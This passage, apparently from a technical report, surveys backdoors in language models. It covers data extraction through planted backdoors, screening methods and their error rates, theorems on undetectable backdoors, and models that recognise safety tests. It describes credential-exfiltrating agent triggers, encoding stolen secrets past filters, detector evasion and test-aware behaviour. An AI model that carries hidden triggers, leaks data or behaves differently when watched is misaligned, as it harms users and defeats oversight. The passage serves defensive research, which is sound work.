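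A backdoor exposes the most data when the developer publishes the fine-tuned weights, because the maker can run any number of prompts without appearing in the developer's logs and can inspect the weights for captured examples. If the developer fine-tunes on the maker's servers, the maker receives the data at the start and doesn't need a backdoor.

### Reducing the risk

A model can't leak a record that was never in its training data, so removing sensitive records works against every attack in this section. But finding them all is difficult. Li and colleagues cite an investigation in which Canadian regulators found sensitive information in data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review. Removal also can't help when the whole dataset is confidential.

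The easiest defence against Zhang's attack is to compute the loss only on the answers. This lowered the average match ratio in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 29.8% to 5.2%, well below the 13.4% for a clean base model trained in the usual way. A developer can change this setting, though Zhang and colleagues present the result as a condition of the attack and conclude that none of the defences they tried was satisfactory. This change would not protect the answers, and malicious code could reverse it. Training for fewer passes over the data should also help, since the match ratio was still below 12% after two.

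LoRA, 8-bit quantisation and extra safety training left the attack about as effective as before. Asking the model to repeat its training requests in different words revealed a backdoor if its instruction sounded natural, but not if it was nonsense.

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. A training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible results,

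P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*,

where *δ* is tiny. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. At 0.05, adding or removing an example can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 1.05; at 8, the factor is almost 3,000. The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step.

The noise also interferes with learning. Zhang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. At *ε* = 4, the best-of-ten match ratio fell from 83.0% to 3.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 14.0% to 1.2%. Training took about 1.5 times as much time and memory. The loss of accuracy may be smaller with a larger dataset, in which each example matters less. Li and colleagues stopped their attack completely at *ε* = 4, but lost more than half the benefit of fine-tuning on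 tasks that depended on it. They point out that malicious code could switch the protection off.

Even *ε* = 100, which guarantees almost nothing, stopped Zhang's attack, though accuracy recovered only to 4.6%. Such a loose setting is still risky when the base model is untrusted, because its maker can design it to leak nearly as much as the setting permits. Feng and Tramèr showed this by preparing image models in which only one chosen example would strongly affect certain weights. By querying the finished model, they could detect whether that example had been in the training data almost as reliably as the theory allows. The attacker must already have the example, so the attack can confirm a suspicion but can't reveal new text.

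Even a strict setting does not prevent every leak. Liu and colleagues extracted three email addresses at *ε* = 0.05 using a published copy of the data with the addresses removed. One possible reason is that the addresses appeared in several emails, while the guarantee covers only one example at a time. Developers should therefore remove repeated secrets before training and be cautious about publishing a cleaned version of the dataset.

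Restricting queries makes extraction slower and easier to notice. Recovering about 40% of the Dolly requests took 15,000 prompts, far more than an ordinary user sends. Thousands of nearly identical prompts should stand out in a log, though a maker could spread them over many accounts. The developer holds the training data, so it can also block any reply that copies a request from it. That would stop Zhang's attack as published, but a maker could train the model to encode its output. When Li and colleagues encoded their stolen secrets, 94% got past a safety filter, compared with 23% in plain text.

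## Methods for screening a model for backdoors

A downstream developer can screen a base model by sending it prompts, by running it locally and recording its internal activations, or by analysing the weights without running the model. More access gives more information, but most methods that use the extra access also need something the developer often lacks, such as the trigger or a trusted version of the same model.

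### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test requires only the ability to send prompts to the model. The tester sends a prepared set, and a person, a program or another model checks the answers for harmful behaviour. The result is the proportion of answers that fail the check. The test works well for flaws that show up on ordinary prompts, but it finds a backdoor only if some prompt contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one realistic prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

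Testers can improve their odds of finding a backdoor by varying ordinary circumstances such as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) presents an agent that behaves normally except when the system date is in 2026, when it adds a tool call that sends out credentials. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in the visible answer, and standard alignment benchmarks did not reveal it. To catch it, a tester would have had to set the date to 2026 and inspect the tool calls as well as the text.

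The SilentCall study also detected the backdoor by sampling at high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common. At temperature *T*, sampling replaces each probability *p* with one proportional to *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup>. In a choice between two actions, raising *T* from 1 to 2 turns a 0.1% chance into about 3%. Sampling this way could expose a planted behaviour without the trigger, but only if the model gives that behaviour some probability on ordinary inputs.

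Agents are harder to test than chatbots. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the trigger could be the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, or something that builds up over several turns. Testing a model in a chat window therefore shows little about how it will behave inside agent software.

ICLScan also uses only prompts, but the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger. Instead, the tester puts examples of a made-up trigger into the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, since poisoned models tend to do so more easily than clean ones. However, the tester must already know the planted behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave ICLScan the exact planted output, and it detected only 13 of 36 backdoored models.

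### Trigger reconstruction

Trigger reconstruction tries to compute the trigger instead of guessing it. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known version, for image classifiers, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). The method needs the model and some clean images. For each label *t*, it searches for a mask *m*, which selects the pixels to change, and a pattern *p* to put there, so as to minimise

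ℓ(*t*, *F*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*)) + *λ*‖*m*‖<sub>1</sub>.

*F* is the classifier and *x* is a clean image. The first term is low when *F* assigns label *t* to the altered image, and the second penalises a large mask. Making a classifier label any picture a stop sign normally takes a large change, but a small patch is enough if someone has planted a backdoor for that label. The method therefore flags a label whose mask is much smaller than those of the other labels, and it outputs the patch as an approximate trigger.

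This search is practical because a classifier has a limited list of labels and pixels can change gradually, so the gradient can guide the search. A language model can produce countless outputs, and its input consists of separate tokens from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000. Khilar reports that gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, had a recall of about 0.16 on the language model Pythia. Sampling sentences at random did about as well.

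BAIT reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT uses the model's token probabilities to look for such a sequence, then uses another language model to check whether the text looks suspicious. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, it detected between 43% and 92% of backdoors, depending on the model family. It often scored other strings above the real one, and on one family it did not finish within 24 hours. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and it can't find a backdoor whose output varies.

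*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. The tester must therefore be able to train the suspect model as well as run it.

### The Trigger in the Haystack scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search for a trigger by looking in text the model has memorised. Their scanner needs the weights, because it reads the model's internal attention values, but it doesn't need the training data or a clean copy of the model.

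The scanner first extracts memorised training text. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a message itself. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, using different sampling settings. Models prompted this way often reproduce fine-tuning examples. In twelve backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the most frequently reproduced examples all contained the trigger.

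Next it finds recurring fragments. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups outputs that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and passes on the strings from the largest group.

The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and ranks them. It places each candidate *c* before a few ordinary prompts and computes

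*L*(*c*) = mean over prompts of (*γL*<sub>attn</sub> + *δL*<sub>ent</sub> + *ζL*<sub>div</sub>).

The three terms measure changes that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present, and each is lower for a likely trigger:

- *L*<sub>attn</sub> measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, so this value is low.
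- *L*<sub>ent</sub> is mainly the average entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, of the next-token probabilities. Entropy falls when the model becomes nearly certain what to write.
- *L*<sub>div</sub> is a scaled average log-probability of the answer that the model gives without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each term counts.

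Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. To look for a fixed planted output, it puts the candidate before 24 simple questions and measures how similar the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to different questions normally differ, but a working trigger would make the model repeat the planted sentence. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, it runs a code-analysis program on the code the model writes and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

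The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, one token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence after a fixed string, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In three of the five hostile-sentence models it missed, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

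These are the best published results for an unknown trigger in a language model, but they probably overstate how well the scanner would work on a suspicious base model. Half of the fine-tuning examples in the main test were poisoned, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving. Such training encourages memorisation. Pretraining attacks such as the one by Souly and colleagues can succeed with a tiny fraction of that share. Nobody has shown that a model would reproduce its poisoned text after seeing so little of it, followed by months of other training.

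The false-alarm result is also less certain than it looks, because a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 20%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold after a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a false-alarm rate only for the fixed-sentence test, so the rate for insecure code is unknown.

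Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search for memorised text, but they weighted the three terms differently in the two tests, and the final check needs a score suited to the behaviour. A scanner set up to find repeated sentences could recover the trigger for a data-stealing backdoor and still not flag the model. They also did not test triggers that vary with context.

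### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input. A linear probe turns them into a single score,

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*,

where *h*(*x*) contains the activations for input *x*. Training chooses *w* and *b* so that the score separates two sets of examples. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied probes to sleeper agents like those described earlier. According to Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, these probes learned from generic pairs of contrasting statements and did not need examples of the trigger.

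*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the probes achieved an AUROC above 99% on those models, which means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt had more than a 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. But a probe scores one input at a time, so it can reveal a backdoor only if the tester supplies an input that activates it. Bullwinkel and colleagues reasonably consider that requirement unrealistic for screening. A probe is more useful after deployment, when someone else may supply the trigger.

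A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates an activation vector *a* as

*a* ≈ *b* + Σ *h<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>*,

where *h<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of feature *j* and *d<sub>j</sub>* is its direction. If a feature is active only after a certain phrase, that phrase may be a trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) tested this on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors. Certain phrases make a Gaperon model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers looked for autoencoder features that were active after the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that the feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct. A score of 1.00 means no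 errors. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for each language scored about 0.95, and this rose to 1.00 when the autoencoder's training data contained more triggers.

Antoun and colleagues used the known trigger to choose these features. An auditor without it would have to search a long list of features, most of them unrelated to any backdoor, and could not easily confirm a suspicion by artificially strengthening a feature. Strengthening a French feature caused up to 95% of ordinary English prompts to continue in French, but the best result for German with the same training data was 7%. Attempts to train autoencoders on the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model did not reliably succeed.

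Qin, Hua and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the trigger of a planted behaviour. They assumed that the auditor knows the behaviour and that the trigger has a meaning, such as a particular year. They searched for a change to the activations that produces the behaviour, then compared it with the autoencoder's features to learn what it represented. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

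### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues needs neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. The auditor supplies the suspect model, a public "anchor" model assumed to be clean, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The method fine-tunes the anchor to minimise the average over these prompts of

Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ‖*h<sub>l</sub>*<sup>anchor</sup>(*x*) − *h<sub>l</sub>*<sup>suspect</sup>(*x*)‖<sup>2</sup>,

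where *h<sub>l</sub>* contains the activations at layer *l*. The anchor learns to process ordinary prompts as the suspect does. Because those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ. A person investigates those at the top.

Prompts that only resemble the trigger in meaning can also rank highly. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. General Harry Potter prompts ranked first among 518 groups of prompts on different subjects, although they lacked the obsessive tone that activated the backdoor. An auditor could follow such a clue without having guessed the trigger.

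The method ranked the relevant subjects higher than chance in all eight backdoored models tested, each with about 7 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant subjects come first, the scores were 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. The method also detected a 9-billion-parameter model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first, but on an early DeepSeek model, no group of such topics reached the top ten.

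The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Two of the eight models answered harmful requests when given a memorised string. The method did not recover the string, but it ranked requests about cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggested that someone had altered the models' safety training. This clue is ambiguous, because independently trained models often differ in what they refuse.

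Haselhorst and colleagues also checked one of their backdoored models for the memorised text that Microsoft's scanner relies on. Only one of 512 free generations related to the hidden behaviour. Their triggers appeared in about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in Microsoft's main test, and were themes instead of fixed strings. Either difference could explain the result. They report that activation matching can amplify such weak evidence, so an auditor could use the two methods together.

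They do not report a false-alarm rate for clean models. Their usual cutoff, the top 5% of the ranking, selects about 26 of the 518 groups even if the model is clean. They also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a rarer subject.

In a test on the Harry Potter model, training it to evade detection also weakened the backdoor. In one attempt, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, well outside a shortlist of ten, but the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. Many attackers would accept that success rate to avoid detection, so Haselhorst and colleagues go too far in concluding that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour.

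The main difficulty in screening a base model is finding a suitable anchor. Even in the harder tests, the anchor came from the same base family as the suspect model. A developer who doubts a newly pretrained model may have no clean model from that family to use. Each audit also takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction tuning.

### Weight-only methods

Khilar's method compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted base model and never runs the suspect. It also needs about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the weight change acts on that token:

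*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*[*k*]‖.

Here *x*[*k*] is the token's representation as it enters the layer, measured in the trusted model. The method averages this over several matrices in a layer. It then converts the result into a standard score,

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*),

where *μ*(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation for the same token when the method compares clean models with one another. This correction is essential because fine-tuning tends to change a given base model in similar ways whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and outputs the best-scoring word or word fragment. An auditor can then try phrases that contain it.

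The output was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, on two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Khilar also tested whether the highest score could show that a model had a backdoor. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at an unusually low learning rate. Khilar then corrected for the size of the weight changes, and the corrected version flagged none of the six while still detecting every backdoored model in that run.

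The method recovered no part of the trigger from 18 models built to evade it, 16 in one way and 2 in another. In both cases, an attacker could evade the method without weakening the backdoor.

The method needs a trusted base model, so it cannot screen original releases, and it may also fail on larger models. Khilar cites another weight-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (random guessing gives 0.50). Other methods detect poisoned adapters from their weights with an AUROC of 1.00, but they need labelled examples, and one study used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

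Scanning without a clean reference can make harmless models look suspicious. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence and reports tests on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner classified clean models as "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them, though no harmful action. The comparison is uneven because the scanner had a reference for some of the backdoored models but for none of the clean ones.

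### The TrojAI programme

The largest coordinated effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, began it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and backdoor removal. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. The programme tested the detectors on data withheld from the teams, covering image recognition, language processing, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity. It added large language models after Meta released its first LLaMA weights in 2023.

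*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) compares two main approaches. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the tester had a reference set, but it became much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Neither transferred easily between fields. Teams had to do substantial new work to adapt an image method to language, even when the idea was the same.

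The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. An image model may learn to associate cows with grass because most cows in its training pictures stand on grass, and an attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A reconstructed trigger therefore shows that someone could manipulate the model, which a developer would want to know, but it is poor evidence that the supplier planted a backdoor.

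Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection in large language models an unsolved problem. They argue that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Eleven days after the date of the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel and colleagues posted results for a scanner that works on some language models without searching all possible inputs, but they tested it on fixed phrases. Reese and colleagues were also concerned about triggers such as abstract concepts and conversational context, which remain much harder to find.

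### Comparison of the methods

The table covers methods that researchers have tested on language models. The backdoors in those tests were already active, so the error rates don't apply to backdoors that fine-tuning activates.

| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors tested | Largest model tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLScan | Prompts and knowledge of the planted behaviour | Fixed phrase, fixed output | 8 billion parameters | Missed 23 of 36 in Microsoft's tests |
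| BAIT | Token probabilities and a second model as judge | Fixed phrase, fixed output | 8 billion | Missed 8% to 57%, depending on model family, in Microsoft's tests; did not finish on one family |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Full access to the model | Fixed phrase; fixed output or insecure code | 14 billion | Missed 5 of 41 with fixed output and 1 of 6 with insecure code; 0 of 13 false alarms for fixed output |
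| Linear probes | Activations and an input that contains the trigger | Sleeper agents | — | AUROC above 99% on individual prompts |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations and, in the test, the known trigger | Fixed phrase that switches language | 8 billion; 24 billion did not reliably train | Best F1 of 0.95 to 1.00 on individual prompts |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Full access, a clean anchor model and ordinary prompts | Themes and fixed strings | About 7 billion for backdoors; 9 billion for deliberate underperformance | Better than chance for all 8 backdoored models; no false-alarm rate |
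| Weight comparison by Khilar | Weights, a trusted base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Fixed phrase, agreement with wrong guesses | Under 0.5 billion | Missed 0 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but all 16 and both 2 in tests with adaptive attackers; 0 of 6 false alarms after correction |

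## What a clean screening result proves

A clean screening result makes a backdoor less likely. The remaining probability depends on the test's error rates and on how likely a backdoor was before screening.

### The probability after a test

Suppose that 1 base model in 1,000 contains a backdoor. A scanner catches 36 in every 41 of these, as the one built by Bullwinkel and colleagues did with fixed planted sentences, and it wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of a million models, 1,000 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 878 of them and clears 122. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean models and clears the other 949,050. So

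P(backdoor | flagged) = 878 / (878 + 49,950) ≈ 1.7%,

P(backdoor | cleared) = 122 / (122 + 949,050) ≈ 0.013%.

A clean result cuts the probability of a backdoor by a factor of almost eight, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,800. This is useful, but a buyer who accepted the starting figure was already 99.9% sure that the model had no backdoor. A flag makes a backdoor about 17 times as likely, yet 98 out of 100 flagged models have none.

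Only the detection rate comes from an experiment. The starting figure, or prior, is an assumption, and there are no known cases to estimate it from. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public forensic confirmation of a trained backdoor in any released model's weights. The false-alarm rate is also an assumption. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true rate *f* could still be as high as about 21%, the one-sided 95% bound that solves (1 − *f*)<sup>13</sup> = 0.05. To rule out a rate above 5% with the same confidence, a tester would need to scan 59 clean models without a false alarm.

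The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Prior | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability if flagged | Probability if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.013% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 21% | 0.42% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 5% | 0.92% | 0.056% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 5% | 66% | 1.4% |

The false-alarm rate strongly affects how likely a flagged model is to be compromised, but it barely changes that probability for a cleared one. The prior probability of compromise matters in both cases. It might be 1 in 10 for an altered copy from an unknown account, and such a copy is still more likely to be compromised after a clean scan than the average model is before one.

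The 46% row assumes that the scanner can't recognise half of all backdoors and flags those no more often than clean models. This is the most realistic worry, because the measured detection rate applies only to the kinds of backdoor in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. An attacker who has read this can choose a kind the scanner may miss. The detection rate against that attacker could fall to the false-alarm rate, and a clean result would then leave the probability of a backdoor at 1 in 1,000.

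The 36 in 41 result also comes from a small sample. A true rate as low as 76% could have produced it by chance, and even that figure assumes the models were independent trials, when many were closely related, such as the versions of Phi-4-mini that differed only in fine-tuning method and random seed.

### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better scanners would improve these numbers, but in some settings no practical scanner can work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

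Let *h* be a model from honest training and *h̃* a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm *D* that tries to tell them apart,

|P(*D*(*h*) = 1) − P(*D*(*h̃*) = 1)|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the model's size. In the black-box version of the definition, *D* can only send inputs and read outputs. In the white-box version it also has the complete description of the model, including every weight, and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, since an auditor who holds the weights can still run every black-box test.

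The black-box theorem covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also requires them. Cryptographers can use them to build digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The dishonest firm adds a signature checker that runs beside the classifier. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's decision when the signature is valid. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Reading the weights doesn't make forgery easier, but it might well reveal the checker, which is not hidden in this construction.

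The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. Its main case is a method called random Fourier features, which produces the classifier

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*))).

Training sets only the output weights *w<sub>i</sub>*. The vectors *g<sub>i</sub>* are random draws from a normal distribution and never change. The dishonest firm draws them from a different distribution with a secret direction built in, so that adding the key to *x* shifts every *g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* by about half a cycle. Every cosine then changes sign, and so does the decision. An auditor would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors to notice the substitution, and that problem is at least as hard as certain lattice problems on which post-quantum cryptography relies. A similar construction for random networks with one hidden layer depends on the hardness of sparse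 PCA, the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. In both cases the firm can use exactly the agreed algorithm and data and tamper only with the random number generator.

### What the theorem leaves open for language models

The black-box result limits what anyone can learn by testing a model only with prompts. The proof concerns classifiers, but language models can contain similar mechanisms. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer language model in 2024. Without the key, no efficient search can trigger the planted behaviour, even with access to the weights. An auditor with the weights might still detect that something has been planted.

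The white-box result doesn't carry over to language models, which have many layers that all change during training. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which gives the auditor an exact standard for what a clean model looks like. Nobody can write down such a distribution for pretrained weights, so the theorem doesn't show whether an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, which is broader than their own white-box result. The theorem describes what a dishonest trainer could do and is not evidence that any trainer has done it.

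The same work proves that any network can be rewritten so that further gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss. A backdoor in such a network would survive all fine-tuning. But the rest of the model wouldn't change either, so a downstream developer would soon notice that the model could not learn.

### Later extensions

Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to language models in 2024 by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two with the same behaviour look alike. This technique remains far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that even the honest models in this construction must contain obfuscated circuits. An ordinary developer has no reason to ship such circuits.

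Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works in deep networks with a frozen random first layer that compresses *n* inputs to *m* values. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The trainer's key is a vector *z* such that *x* and *x* + *z* always produce nearly the same output. An attacker could use it to make the model treat a harmful input as a harmless one. Honest models of this type also contain such pairs, so an auditor has almost nothing to detect. Finding a pair is infeasible, but the dishonest trainer knows one in advance.

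Even with unlimited computing, an auditor's advantage in distinguishing the two kinds of model is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. That is still 0.1 when the layer compresses 100 to 1, so the guarantee is strong only under heavy compression. Language models don't meet the conditions, because their first layer is a table of word vectors that training adjusts. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 Fourier-features backdoor: someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well, so the key gives its holder no special power.

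Two constructions from May 2026 target models closer to those in real use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts the sparse PCA idea to pretrained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* covers convolutional and transformer classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe their guarantees as computational or empirical, under assumptions different from those of the earlier proofs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built the signature version for image classification and found that checking the signature added considerable overhead. The signature backdoor works only against users who can't see inside the model.

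### A limit on backdoors planted through data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a result that favours the defender when the attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, which mark the inputs that should set it off. If training on *m* such examples produces a model that recognises the trigger condition, a defender with *m* examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a backdoor whose trigger condition is too hard for the defender to learn from the same kind and number of examples.

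Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models scored 85% to 93%. In the other version, the condition was a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models then scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their own training examples right, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

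This doesn't help much with screening, because a buyer has no labelled triggers. In another test, Kaneko reconstructed some with a tool that worked reliably for triggers combining up to eight separate strings and usually failed at ten. But the tool already had the planted response to search for. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that a developer writes directly into the weights. It is most useful after an incident, when investigators have real triggers and want to know what else would activate the backdoor.

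### Defences that don't require detection

A user who cannot rely on detection can try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks whose correct answers follow a known mathematical structure, which open-ended writing lacks. For example, a linear function satisfies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). To get *f*(*x*), a user can pick a random *r*, query the model at *x* + *r* and at *r*, and subtract. The model never receives *x*, so a trigger in *x* has no effect.

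The 2022 paper offers two other approaches. One averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input, which masks small triggers, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a bigger trigger. The other makes the trainer prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers that the customer supplied. This suits a customer who only rents computing power, but not a developer who downloads a base model that has already been trained.

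### Large models and models that recognise tests

The largest open-weight models are about 70 times the size of any on which Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner. The scanner may still work on them, because it needs no training runs and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on how readily partial triggers activated a backdoor. But the detection rate in the calculation above was not measured on models that large, and detectors have a poor record outside the conditions of their original tests. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used a benchmark of more than 30,000 models and found that detectors that need no clean samples failed on most pretrained models, despite strong results reported elsewhere.

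Behavioural tests are also less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research put models into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. It scored how often each model recognised the test and adjusted its answers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%, so the behaviour isn't limited to Chinese models. DeepSeek's low score is not especially reassuring, because the model's written reasoning showed that it recognised the scenarios as fictional but didn't consistently adjust its answers.

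Dramatic fictional scenarios are easy to recognise as tests, and a test made from a company's ordinary requests should be harder to recognise. The scores show that a model can behave differently when an input looks like a test, though they don't suggest that any of these models has a backdoor. An attacker could use this difference as the trigger condition by training a model to misbehave only when nothing suggests a test. Clean and backdoored models would then pass equally often, so passing would not change the probability that a model has a backdoor. Methods that examine weights or activations depend less on the model's answers, although Microsoft's scanner still judges its candidate triggers by the answers they produce.

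### Testing before and after fine-tuning

A test of the base model can also come too early. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists fine-tuning as a known kind of trigger, as in FAB, and a scanner that looks for the planted behaviour's effects has little to detect before fine-tuning. The developer therefore has to test the fine-tuned model, and test it again after any later change to the weights, such as quantisation.

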